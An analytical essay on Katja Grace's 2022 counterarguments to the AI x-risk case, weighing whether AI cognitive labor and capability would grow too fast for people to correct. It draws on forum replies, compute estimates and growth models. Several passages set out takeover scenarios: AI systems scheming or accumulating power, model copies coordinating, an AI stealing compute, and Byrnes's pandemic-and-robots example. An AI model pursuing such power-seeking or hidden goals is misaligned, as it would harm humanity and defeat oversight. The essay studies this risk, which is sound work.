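# Katja Grace and fast-takeoff proponents on whether AI cognitive labor will grow too fast to correct

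## The argument Grace questioned and the two quantities she found missing

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI will kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from people. Part of the usual argument for this risk concerns how fast AI will improve. If a machine became vastly more capable than humanity over a weekend, people would have no second chance to make it safe, though they might have plenty of time to try again if the change took thirty years. People who study the question disagree about which is likelier and about whether the slower change would be much safer.

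Katja Grace founded AI Impacts, a research project that tries to forecast the effects of human-level AI. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) set out the standard argument for catastrophe and listed the steps she thought were missing ("x-risk" means existential risk). Two of these concern quantities: how much new thinking AI will supply, and how fast AI intelligence will grow. The AI Impacts page is dated 31 August 2022. On 14 October, Grace posted the text to LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI, and most of the public argument about it took place there.

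### The basic case

Grace reconstructed the basic case from conversations with people in the field and "various reading", so it isn't any single author's argument. She calls a system superhuman if it is somewhat more capable than the most capable human, which is a lower bar than the word suggests.

Her first premise is that any superhuman AI system is likely to be goal-directed. Such a system looks for ways to bring about some outcome, whereas a calculator only answers what someone types in. Goal-directed systems are commercially useful, and training may produce them even when nobody intends it. A more abstract argument is that a system with muddled goals has some reason to clarify them and pursue them more consistently.

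The second premise is that the outcomes these systems aim for will be about as bad, from a human point of view, as an empty universe. Nobody knows how to specify what people want, or how to make a trained system reliably adopt a goal even if they could specify it, and a slightly wrong goal may still give an AI reason to seize control of everything. Such a goal can also look fine for a while. Grace's example is an AI whose only goal is to maximize a company's revenue. It earns the company money until it has enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that wreck the society around it.

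The third premise matters most here. Grace writes that if most goal-directed superhuman systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because such systems, in the numbers and sizes likely to exist, could take control of the future from humans. She gives two ways this could happen, and the premise holds if either one works.

On the rapid route, superhuman AI might destroy humanity through extraordinary ability at designing technology or at strategic scheming, or it might first gain that ability in an intelligence explosion, a cycle in which AI improves AI and each round comes faster than the last. Grace adds that either version could happen because the AI reaches exceptional heights of intelligence, or because highly destructive ideas are within reach of a mind only mildly better than ours.

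On the gradual route, AI systems come to control the future by accumulating power and resources over time. They can do this more easily than people because they are far more intelligent.

Grace's objection about speed applies to the rapid route. She knows of no strong reason to expect AI capabilities to grow very fast around the human level, and if she is right, the argument can't rely on an intelligence explosion. Her objection doesn't affect the gradual route. It also doesn't affect the version of the rapid route in which a mind slightly better than ours finds a way to kill everybody, since that requires no explosion.

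Grace's objection about quantity applies to both routes. What a set of AI systems can do probably depends on their total cognitive labor, or combined thinking work, and the basic case doesn't estimate that total. Grace thinks that if the total starts small and stays small for a long time, immediate catastrophe becomes unlikely and people have a better chance against a gradual takeover.

Counting in totals makes sense only given an earlier entry in Grace's list, where she argues that human power comes mostly from large numbers of people sharing and accumulating what they learn, and much less from how clever any one of them is. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, about as smart as any scientist has been, joined it. So she doubts that one entity somewhat smarter than a person could out-invent a society. She concedes an exception in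 a footnote. If several people can solve mathematics problems of difficulty 9 and nobody can solve a 10, then humanity as a whole cannot solve a 10 either, and the first AI that can do so has passed everyone at once while being only a little better than the best individual. The total amount of thinking is a poor guide for problems of that type, and discovering a highly destructive idea could well be one of them.

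### Takeoff, feedback loops and correction

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so could build a better one still. He called this an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the idea on a blog in 2008. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project might far surpass the rest of the world in a very short time, while Hanson expected improvement to spread across many projects and a whole economy. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom defined a fast takeoff as lasting minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. In 2018 Paul Christiano defined slow takeoff by economic growth instead. Under his definition,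 takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even that would be far faster growth than the world economy has ever had. Here, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to months and a slow one lasts years or decades, unless an author sets another threshold.

In this debate, a feedback loop means AI helping to build better AI, which then helps more in the next round. The loop is an intelligence explosion only if the rounds keep getting faster.

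Correction means noticing that AI systems are acting against human interests, and repairing or stopping them before the harm is irreversible. Grace's own phrase is "humanity's prospects for controlling a slow-moving AI power grab", which is somewhat narrower because it starts from a power grab already under way. Correction also includes finding the fault in a system before it has taken any power.

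### What Grace means by a gap

Grace uses "gap" in a deliberately weak sense, to mean that she does not know what goes there. The gap may be fillable, and someone may already have filled it in one of the many writings she had not read. She allows that she might even bet on this in a given case. She said she had done no literature review, and she planned to try the arguments out on readers before turning them into reference pages for AI Impacts.

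Filan (2021) had already interviewed Grace about takeoff speeds and counterarguments to AI catastrophe in *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, more than a year before the post.

Many of the gaps concern the strength of a force that pushes in a dangerous direction. There may well be economic pressure toward goal-directed AI, but Grace asks how much, and how goal-directed a system has to be before it causes a disaster. AI values will differ from human values, but she asks by how much, and how much difference is too much. Nearly any goal gives its owner some reason to want control of the universe. Grace says this is true of her own wish for some good romance, but she spends very little time trying to take over the universe because it would take an absurd amount of effort. In the entries on quantity and speed, she questions the third premise in the same way.

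For nearly every gap, Grace also describes what the world might look like if the gap turned out to matter. This unusual step lets readers check her descriptions against events, including those that happened after she wrote.

Around the new year of 2023, van der Merwe and Stafforini interviewed Grace for their newsletter *Future Matters*, and she said more bluntly that the argument needs to be more quantitative in almost every part. She guessed that it goes wrong because people in her circle tend to treat a force as either infinitely intense or absent. When they hear about a feedback loop in AI capabilities, they picture one that takes over the world in seconds, although technology has long helped to improve technology without that happening.

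In the same interview she sketched a way to set up the quantity question, which is to take all the new cognitive labor, ask what fraction of it pursues goals, and then ask what fraction of that pursues goals people would rather it did not. If *L* is the total, *g* the goal-directed share and *b* the share of that with bad goals, the labor working against people is *L* × *g* × *b*. This treats the first two premises as multipliers on the third rather than as yes-or-no claims. A large *L* can be harmless if *g* or *b* is small, though even a tiny share can be dangerous when *L* is large enough.

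Despite her long list of uncertainties, Grace thinks enough of them might resolve badly that existential risk from AI is "a reasonable concern", though she does not see how anyone would come to think it "overwhelmingly likely". When van der Merwe and Stafforini asked her for a number, she gave 7 percent, which she had reached by assigning probabilities to the parts of the argument and combining them in a spreadsheet. Her guess without the spreadsheet was close to that, maybe 10 percent, but she worried that her earlier answer had anchored her. A 7 percent chance of existential catastrophe is enormous by ordinary standards, so her disagreement is with people who are nearly certain of doom.

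### The response

When the interviewers asked which weak point mattered most to her own assessment, Grace chose the question of how close AI values would come to human ones, rather than quantity or speed. Most of the long LessWrong thread also concerns whether AI can learn what people care about, and much of it discusses her comparison with computer-generated faces. She argued that image generators do not leave noses off faces, so there is little reason to expect a trained AI to leave out some essential part of human values. Few commenters took up the two entries on amounts, and several of those who did were not proponents of fast takeoff. Grace does not seem to have replied in the thread.

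The closest thing to a reply from the fast-takeoff side was a tweet by Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit Yudkowsky co-founded. He was answering Ronny Fernandez, who liked Grace's post and had asked several people at the institute for their views on Twitter. The tweet had one line for each of the four parts of Grace's list, and Soares's colleague Rob Bensinger copied it into the thread. Soares praised Grace for stating her view openly and added that he would probably not find time for more. One of his four lines concerned the power of superhuman thinking, but the commenters focused on the line about faces, and the discussion returned to values.

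Another commenter used Grace's own method to argue in the other direction, suggesting that listing the obstacles that remain in each of the worlds she describes might move a reader toward "overwhelmingly likely" after all. This commenter's own figure was 80 percent. This is a fair use of her scenarios, because several of them describe a danger that arrives late or in a weaker form, and a reader could find every one plausible without feeling safe.

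Matthew Barnett, then at the forecasting group Epoch, recorded a conversation about the post between Fernandez and Ege Erdil and linked it in the thread. Most of it is also about values and faces, but they briefly discuss speed. Erdil thought it pretty unlikely that somebody would build an AI in a basement and have it take over the world. Like Grace, he expected many AIs with many different goals. But he objected that the post offered nothing to change the mind of a reader who expects a sudden breakthrough to produce one AI far more capable than anything else on the planet. If such an AI had bad goals, he did not see how people would escape a big disaster. Fernandez did not imagine that one group "makes a god overnight" either, though he expected godlike systems eventually. Despite agreeing on speed, the two were far apart on the overall danger. Fernandez put it at 60 or 70 percent or higher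 if anyone builds human-level AI, while Erdil was less worried than Grace.

They did not directly address the amount of cognitive labor, but their discussion of coordination came closest. Erdil argued that AIs with different goals could merge them by building a successor that pursues a weighted mixture, and that companies and governments have no comparable method. Fernandez doubted it would be so easy, since large neural networks may understand their own workings about as poorly as people understand theirs. If Erdil is right, a given amount of AI thinking would accomplish more than the same amount of human thinking, because less of it would be wasted on internal conflict. Comparing only the total amounts of each would then understate the danger.

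Erdil's complaint about speed is correct, but he is asking for something Grace did not set out to provide. She disputes the reasons for expecting a fast takeoff and does not try to show that people would survive one. Someone with better reasons than those she considered can therefore still expect a fast takeoff. Another of his criticisms seems to me harder to answer.

Grace often writes that some claim may not be true, and Erdil could not tell whether he should give that claim a probability of 10 percent or 90 percent. She asks the other side for magnitudes but mostly leaves her own out of the post.

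## How much new cognitive labor AI would supply

In her entry on quantity, Grace says that AI systems that are together slightly more capable than John von Neumann probably can't take over the world, but that systems as capable as a million present-day civilizations probably can, at least against the humanity of this century. A million civilizations of eight billion people is about 8 × 10^15 people, so the amount of thinking a takeover would need could lie anywhere in a range of nearly sixteen powers of ten, and Grace doesn't guess where.

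Only part of the total counts toward a takeover, because the labor has to be highly intelligent and goal-directed, serve the AI's own goals instead of the ones people built it for, and be used to gain power.

Grace accepts that AI will presumably do most of the world's thinking at some point if people keep building hardware, but she questions how much it will do before then. In the world she describes, the first advanced AI adds a lot of cognitive labor, but only a minuscule fraction of the world's total, and the part spent on scheming is too small to win much power quickly. AI cognitive labor grows fast and becomes the majority after several decades, by which time people have had long practice in dealing with AI power grabs.

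### One fast mind

Two commenters in the LessWrong thread, porby and Dweomite, argued that a mind running on chips may think much faster than a person, so one fast AI may be more like a civilization than a single human.

This fits Grace's way of counting, since one mind at a thousand times human speed does as much thinking as a thousand minds at ordinary speed. A small number of AIs could therefore still supply a large total, depending on how fast they think. The Manhattan Project, for example, used roughly 300,000 person-years. An AI as able as a typical member of the project, thinking a thousand times faster and never sleeping, would do a little over 4,000 working years of thinking per calendar year, so it would take about seventy years to do as much work. At a million times human speed, it would take less than a month.

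A single fast mind can work through a long chain of steps, each depending on the last, faster than the equivalent crowd, most of whom would be waiting. But fast thinking can't do physical work, and much of the Manhattan Project consisted of building and running factories. Grace makes a similar point elsewhere in her post, where she imagines science becoming "lightning fast" only where thinking was the main bottleneck, and gives medicine as a field where it isn't.

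Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also replied in the thread, gives a different reason to think one von Neumann might be enough. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he argues that one or a few AIs able to do science at von Neumann's level (roughly what he means by AGI, artificial general intelligence) could probably arrange the release of a new and deadly pandemic. That would take less thinking than ruling people. But an AI that wants to outlast humanity also has to keep the electricity on and replace its own chips. Byrnes imagines it starting with one remote-controlled robot that builds others out of salvaged car parts. He concedes that this basically wouldn't work if each robot needed a data center with 10,000 high-end GPUs, the processors that do most AI work. So the quantity of AI labor still matters in this scenario, at least for an AI that plans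 to survive.

### Multiplying the fractions

Suppose AI does 10% of the world's cognitive labor, half of that is goal-directed, 1% of the goal-directed part serves the AI's own goals, and a tenth of that goes toward gaining power. These are made-up numbers, but they show how Grace's filters combine:

0.10 × 0.50 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.00005, or 0.005% of all thinking.

The example leaves out her requirement that the labor be highly intelligent, which would shrink the result further.

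If AI does 10% of the thinking and eight billion people do the rest, 0.005% of the total equals the thinking of about 440,000 people, more than four times the staff of the Manhattan Project. How dangerous that is depends a great deal on whether the schemers work together. If 440,000 isolated schemers each worked full time on a separate aim, they might commit many unconnected frauds and thefts, but a single organization of that size could do far more damage.

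The multiplication is misleading here because companies train one model and run many copies of it, and the copies share whatever goals training produced. If a million differently built systems each had a separate 1% chance of having goals of their own, about 10,000 would have them, give or take a couple of hundred. With copies of one model, the 1% is closer to a 1% chance that all the goal-directed labor serves the AI's own goals and a 99% chance that none of it does. If all of it does, 0.5% of the world's thinking goes toward seeking power, equivalent to about 44 million people. If the copies are also alike in whether they seek power at all, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that 5% of the world's thinking goes toward it. The average is 0.005% in every case, but the concern is the small chance of a much larger share.

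Having several companies with different models spreads this risk, though similar data and training methods could give the models similar faults. Copying also makes checking easier, since a fault found in one copy is probably in all of them.

The commenter konstantin argued that copies would cooperate with one another. Grace had already partly agreed, since her best guess is that AI systems coordinate better than people do. The argument is strong if a model's goal is some state of the world, such as a larger market share for one company, because every copy then wants the same thing and can predict that the others do too. Those goals are also the most likely to make power worth having. But if a model's goal is to score well on its assigned task, copies working on different tasks have no reason to help each other.

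The fractions also depend on one another. If most goals don't lead to taking over the universe mainly because doing so is too difficult, as Grace suggests, the last fraction should rise with the first. A system that has little to gain from a power grab as one of a hundred might have much to gain as one of a hundred million. The power-seeking fraction measured while AI labor is scarce could therefore be a poor guide to the fraction later.

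Another problem is that one piece of work can serve two purposes. In Grace's example, an AI writing advertisements might produce copy that satisfies the client and also slightly furthers the AI's goals. All of that labor would be recorded as intended work.

But most of the AI labor in the example does what people want, and some of it could be used to catch the labor that doesn't. Grace also expects companies to sell most AI output and keep the proceeds, which would leave the AI systems with little money or private knowledge to build on. Byrnes doubts that the owners of powerful, well-behaved AIs would use them to protect everyone else from somebody's careless project. He compares this to gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous and which clever people in powerful institutions have failed to ban. His doubt is a fair reason not to assume that the friendly labor cancels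 out the hostile labor.

### How many AIs the existing chips could run

Jaime Sevilla, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, replied to Grace by raising the possibility of a hardware overhang, in which enough computing power is already in place to run very many copies of a human-level AI as soon as one exists. If so, AI labor wouldn't start from a tiny share of cognitive labor.

An overhang is plausible because training a model takes far more computing than running it. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a 2024 essay by the pseudonymous writer devrandom, illustrates this with Llama 3 70B, which Meta trained on a cluster of about 24,000 GPUs. A single Nvidia H100, a common data-center GPU, can generate about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) per second. If one copy needs 40 tokens per second, which is many times faster than people talk, each chip can run 50 copies and the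 training cluster can run 1.2 million. Llama 3 70B couldn't do most jobs, but that many copies of a human-level model would be alarming. Holden Karnofsky argues on his blog Cold Takes that AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources, which would give them the advantage if they coordinated against humanity.

Byrnes went further, writing in the thread that the planet already had "way more than enough GPUs" for AIs that could overpower humanity, and that this would be much more true by the time such AI arrived, which he expected after 2030. He agreed with Grace that the question is relevant and empirical. But he thought her arguments about the power of groups showed only that the danger would be delayed, since there will eventually be groups of AIs too, and he took no comfort in a society of trillions of them.

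A few months later, Byrnes published an estimate of the hardware one such AI would need. He put 75% on a single high-end gaming PC of January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090, being enough to run an AI with von Neumann's ability at human speed. The estimate assumes that somebody already knows how to build the AI and has spent a few years making it efficient. Byrnes also thinks that building it will take important new ideas, so his estimate isn't about a scaled-up language model.

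Byrnes bases his estimate on the brain. A report by Joe Carlsmith estimated that 10^13 to 10^15 spikes pass through the brain's synapses, the connections between neurons, each second, and allowed 1 to 100 arithmetic operations per spike. Byrnes uses 10^13 to 10^14 spikes and 1 operation per spike, which gives at most 10^14 operations per second, about what an RTX 4090 graphics card can do. He would then cut the requirement by perhaps another factor of 100, because software can use the brain's methods without imitating every neuron, just as a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate the transistors of a pocket calculator multiplying them. He admits he gives no justification for the 100.

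Byrnes's estimate may be too low. Spikes are sparse and scattered, and GPUs are bad at scattered operations because they lose so much time fetching data from memory. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a median of 3 × 10^17 operations per second for an AI on a par with humans, five years after its first demonstration. That is 3,000 times Byrnes's figure, even though he considers the forecasters' standard much easier to meet.

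Dividing the world's computing power by each of these requirements gives a rough AI population. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the main designers had sold AI chips equivalent to 15 million H100s, according to a count published that January. An H100 does about 10^15 operations per second. On Byrnes's figure, these chips could run 150 million human-speed von Neumanns, somewhat more than the number of full-time workers in the United States. On the Metaculus figure, they could run 50,000. These populations equal about 2% and 0.0006% of the world's eight billion people. Grace's "minuscule" describes the second population well, but not 150 million von Neumanns.

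The number of copies a developer could run on its own chips also depends on how the AI learns. Byrnes notes that the ratio of training computation to running computation is about ten million times lower when estimated from brains than when extrapolated from language models. A person learns for about thirty years, at the same speed as they think. A developer that compressed those thirty years into three months could then run about 120 copies on the same machines. With a ratio ten million times higher, it could run over a billion. The rest of the world's chips would exist in either case, but someone would have to agree to run the new AI on them, or the AI would have to steal access.

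Byrnes also considers the objection, which would help Grace's case, that the first human-level AI may be so inefficient that it barely runs on the world's largest cluster. He answers that people do far more tinkering on small clusters than on huge ones, so a start-up or university group might well find the crucial method first. So far the leading models have come from companies with enormous clusters, which counts against his guess. But those companies also serve their best models to huge numbers of users at once, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a new frontier model can barely run.

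### How long until AI does half the thinking

Grace's picture requires AI to do less than half of the world's thinking for decades, even if it starts with a tiny share. If it starts at 0.1%, AI labor has to grow 999-fold relative to human labor to reach half. If human labor stays constant and AI labor multiplies by *r* each year, this takes ln 999 / ln *r* years.

| Yearly growth of AI labor | From 0.1% to half | From 10% to half | From one person's worth to eight billion |
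|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 26 years | 8.4 years | 87 years |
| 2.5 times | 7.5 years | 2.4 years | 25 years |
| 4.6 times | 4.5 years | 1.4 years | 15 years |

The slowest rate is arbitrary and gives roughly the "several decades" that Grace imagined. The others come from measurements of computing capacity. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI found that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times per year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. If that continues, the installed total will eventually grow at the same rate. Jason Li's November 2026 analysis for Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the total grew 2.6 times over a year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times. The agent figure combines chip sales with an index of how well each chip performs on such work, and Epoch expects that growth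 to slow.

At rates like these, the starting share matters less than one might expect. AI labor that began as the equivalent of one person and grew 2.5 times per year would match all of humanity's in 25 years. The 3,000-fold disagreement between Byrnes and the Metaculus forecasters amounts to less than nine years of growth at that rate. Grace's timetable therefore requires either a start about as small as one person's labor or much slower growth.

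Growth might well slow. The 15 million H100 equivalents need over 10 gigawatts of power, so a thousand times as many would need over 10,000 gigawatts, about three times the world's average electricity generation. Better chips raise this limit but don't remove it. Growth has already fallen below 3.3 times per year, Epoch AI's average for total capacity since 2022. AI that helps design better AI could instead speed growth up.

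All these rates describe chips rather than labor, though, and many chips do no relevant work. Epoch AI points out that the top AI companies don't use much of the world's AI computing, and that some of the rest probably goes to image generation and recommender systems. Chips used this way add nothing to the present total of relevant labor, but they belong in the overhang because their owners could put them to other work. OpenAI and Anthropic increased their computing power by around 4 times in 2025, faster than the industry as a whole. If that continues, a growing part of all AI labor will come from copies of a few models, and the fractions in Grace's product will become less independent.

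The bigger difference between capacity and labor is what the models can do. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The success rate rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months, while the world's computing capacity grew less than threefold.

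A success rate doesn't measure the quantity of labor either. It can't rise above 100%, and a client who receives a project from an AI with a 41% success rate still has to pay somebody to check it. The index also doesn't count how many projects AI agents complete for paying clients, so we can't use it to determine whether AI now does anywhere near 0.1% of the world's thinking.

But the index does show why the smooth growth of chips could be a bad guide to the growth of labor. If a model can't do a job, using extra chips to run more copies adds almost nothing, because those copies will mostly fail too. Once a new model can do the job, every chip that can run it could be used for that work, so the supply of labor for that job can jump within weeks without any new data centers.

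## Whether AI improving AI would be fast

Better models arrive sooner if AI helps to build them, and Grace asks how much sooner in the entry on speed in her list. She finds it unlikely at first sight that a superhuman AI could rapidly destroy the world, since nothing else ever has, and she looks at two common arguments that it could.

One argument for fast growth is that AI will build better AI in a feedback loop. Katja Grace replies that feedback loops, including the familiar one of technology improving technology, run at very different speeds, so anyone confident of doom needs evidence that this one is fast. Jaime Sevilla, who challenged her on the hardware overhang, found her point about speed plausible.

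Her comparison is less reassuring over long periods. The world economy took very roughly a thousand years to double in farming times and now takes a couple of decades, so the familiar feedback loop did speed up a great deal, though slowly enough for people to live through it.

### The step from apes to humans

The other argument comes from biology. *AI Takeoff*, a reference page on the idea, credits Yudkowsky with observing that a small genetic difference between chimpanzees and humans made humans far more capable. If small changes in brains have such large effects, any advance past human level might produce something unimaginably superhuman.

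Grace doubts that the small changes between chimps and people made individuals so much cleverer. Some of those changes may just have helped people communicate. And if one powerful cognitive development did separate people from chimps, AI researchers could find the same insight long before their systems reach human level, or long after.

Language models make that reply more concrete. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so AI benefited from accumulated culture while it was still much worse than people at most jobs, whereas in human evolution the mental abilities came before the accumulated culture.

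Grace had already collected the arguments for sudden progress in AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018). Its reply to the ape argument is that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and hardly at all for physics or engineering. Chimps may be bad at physics because being slightly better at it never helped them survive or reproduce. AI developers do reward small improvements in useful thinking, so they should expect to pass through the intermediate stages that evolution skipped.

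Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) makes the fullest argument on the other side. Human brains are over three times the size of chimp brains, and big brains use a lot of energy and make childbirth dangerous. Natural selection is unlikely to have kept enlarging them for millions of years if each increase had helped much less than the one before. Yudkowsky infers that the returns to better brains did not fall sharply as human brains evolved. Evolution also did not speed up as brains improved, because the brains were not doing the redesigning, whereas AI systems would redesign AI.

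This is decent evidence against a barrier just below human level. It's weaker evidence about what lies above that level, and it doesn't show whether AI would need a week or a decade to make a comparable step. Yudkowsky didn't claim that it did. He named the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" as the key issue, meaning how much extra thinking you get by using thinking to build better minds. He proposed that each side write down its curve for these returns so that some curves could be ruled out using historical evidence. Nine years later, Grace asked for much the same thing.

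AI has improved slowly at some games and quickly at others. Grace points out that chess programs reached amateur level in the 1950s and world-champion level in 1997, so crossing the human range took about forty years. Karl von Wendt, a commenter in the LessWrong thread, brought up AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017. Starting with only the rules of Go, it trained against itself for three days and then beat the AlphaGo version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.

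AlphaGo Zero was a feedback loop because it trained by playing itself, so its opponent improved as it did. But every game of Go ends with a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games in days, while testing a new way to train a large model can take weeks on an expensive cluster. AlphaGo Zero also did not design its successor. So the example only shows that an AI feedback loop can be very fast when each test is very quick and cheap.

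In a one-line reply about the power of superhuman thinking, Nate Soares cited ribosomes, the molecular machines that assemble proteins in every living cell. Evolution produced them without thought, so a capable designer could presumably do remarkable things with matter on that scale. I see no good objection to this as a claim about how much room there is above human ability, and Grace guesses there is a lot, but it doesn't bear on how long AI would take to get there.

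### How often technologies jump

The 2018 list is about discontinuities, where one advance puts some measure of progress far above its previous trend. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes a discontinuous takeoff from a fast but continuous one, and notes that people often confuse the two. AI Impacts concedes that an intelligence explosion wouldn't strictly be a discontinuity, since each step is only a little faster than the last, though it could look like one to the people living through it.

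Three of the other arguments on the list seem strongest now.

One argument for sudden progress is that intelligence might depend on one simple algorithm, so finding it would bring a huge gain at once. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps are rare. It adds that researchers may already have the algorithm and mostly need more hardware and adjustment. This possibility better fits today's leading models, which descend from the transformer, a 2017 design, and it would mean fairly smooth progress.

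A smooth improvement can also cross a threshold, as when boats get gradually better until one can reach the next island. The economic reply is that if guns became a hundred times more useful at a particular bullet speed, manufacturers would spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach it, so buyers would see no great jump in value for money.

The third argument concerns uneven skills. By the time a self-driving car is safe enough to replace a driver everywhere, it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. People can usually use the machine's strengths before then, as drivers already do with navigation. But AI Impacts admits that speed is an exception, because a fast computer that can't drive safely can't make a human driver faster. AI research looks like this exception. As long as a person has to do one step of each research cycle, the cycle can't run faster than that person, so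 automating the last such step could speed up the whole cycle at once.

Grace and her colleagues then checked how often technologies had jumped ahead. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported ten events that clearly put some trend more than a century ahead of its previous rate. Of the 38 trends they examined, 32% had at least one such jump. These jumps occurred at an average rate of about 0.1% per trend per year, but accounted for 14% of all the progress. Grace said discontinuities were more common than she had thought. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the longer page behind these numbers, describes them as a loose upper bound, because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to jump.

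Some of the cases support the threshold argument better than the 2018 reply suggested. Early planes were about as fast as ocean liners but couldn't cross the Atlantic. They kept getting faster before they had the range to cross, so the first non-stop flight, in 1919, was about four times faster than the best liner. The first intercontinental missile followed a similar pattern in 1957. Grace notes that somebody watching the separate trends for rockets and planes could have predicted that jump.

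Whether nuclear weapons were a sudden jump depends on the measure. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful, and then the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. But they weren't clearly cheaper per unit of explosive force, so there may have been no jump in cost. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objected to explaining away the jump like this, since what matters about the bomb is that physics allows it. I think the commenter is right when the question is about catastrophe, because a steady fall in the price of AI labor would be little comfort if the ability to seize power appeared suddenly.

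The study's two AI trends, the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition, had no jump of even ten years' progress. In image recognition, AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning famous in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

But ten years of progress is a very high threshold for AI. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, had been rising about 14 points a year when Epoch described the trend in September 2026. At that rate, a ten-year jump would be 140 points from a single advance, and the highest score that November was 174. A model that delivered three years of progress overnight would alarm people but wouldn't appear in AI Impacts' counts.

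Grace's finding about growth rates may be more useful here. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, then began rising by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

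### Stagnation or explosion

*Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that if AIs are as capable as people and think faster, they will speed up technology, including AI itself. It therefore rejects the idea that AI's contribution to AI research could be of a familiar size. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, isn't a law of physics and depends on how fast engineers think. According to the post, models of AI improving AI give "either stagnation or explosion" and never business as usual with slightly faster growth. An anonymous commenter under Grace's original page similarly thought that humans would become a "third wheel" in the process.

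A small model can test this. Let *A* be AI capability, set to 1 at the start, and suppose that AI does all the research:

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *A*^(*a* − *b*)

Here *a* is how much research gains from better AI, *b* is how quickly ideas get harder to find as AI improves, and *k* is the initial growth rate. Growth accelerates if *a* is larger than *b*, holds steady if they are equal, and slows down if *b* is larger. When *a* − *b* is 0.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. The doubling times then add up to a finite total, so *A* becomes infinite in the model at a finite time, called the runaway point. Nothing real can become infinite, so the model must stop being accurate by then.

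| First doubling | *a* − *b* | Next two doublings | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Runaway point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.2 | 10.4 and 9.1 months | 70 months | 93 months |
| 12 months | 0 | 12 and 12 months | 120 months | never |
| 12 months | −0.2 | 13.8 and 15.8 months | 242 months | never |
| 1 month | 0.2 | 0.9 and 0.8 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| 1 month | −0.2 | 1.1 and 1.3 months | 20 months | never |

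The post is right that exact balance would be a coincidence, but growth can be close enough to balance to look like business as usual for a very long time. If the first doubling takes 12 months and *a* − *b* is 0.02, the runaway point is about 73 years away.

The last row is a bigger problem for the two-way choice. That loop is slowing down, so it counts as "stagnation", yet it reaches a thousandfold improvement in 20 months, while the accelerating loop in the first row takes almost six years. The sign of *a* − *b* determines whether growth accelerates, but whether growth is fast depends heavily on *k*. Grace's objection still holds, because you can identify the loop, and even show that it accelerates, without knowing whether people have years or weeks.

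Yudkowsky's own favourite example illustrates the same point. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, he described the first nuclear reactor, where each generation of splitting atoms produced 1.0006 times as many neutrons as the one before. The reaction doubled about every two minutes, so each generation took roughly a tenth of a second. If each generation had taken a thousandth of a second, the reaction would have doubled in just over one second with the same growth per generation.

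### Whether ideas get harder to find too quickly

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the sceptical case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that good ideas get harder to find, that one slow step can hold up a whole process, and that physical limits eventually constrain progress. One of his examples is Moore's law. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that sustaining it had come to take 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

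That number supports Thorstad less than it seems to. An eighteenfold increase in research effort is a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times over roughly the same four decades. If research effort had grown as fast as transistor counts, as it might with AI researchers running on the chips, *a* would have been around five times *b*, and progress would have accelerated sharply. Ideas did get harder to find, but not nearly fast enough to stop such a loop.

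Thorstad has a better argument for this case: doubling computing power doesn't double the amount of useful thinking. In chess, exponential growth in computing has produced roughly steady gains in playing strength. If AI researchers improve in the same way, *a* could be far smaller than we would estimate from the chip numbers. But chess ratings and research output are on different scales, and nobody knows how large a gain on something like the chess scale would double a researcher's value.

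The model also leaves out several constraints that a real company would face. Until AI can do all the research, people must do the rest. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and the other 10% took as long as before, research would go only ten times faster. Experiments need computing power, and growth in chips depends on factories and electricity as well as cognitive labor. A limit on how good software can get may also cap gains in *A*. These omissions mostly make the model too fast, though the step from 90% to 100% automation could cause a sudden acceleration that its smooth curve misses.

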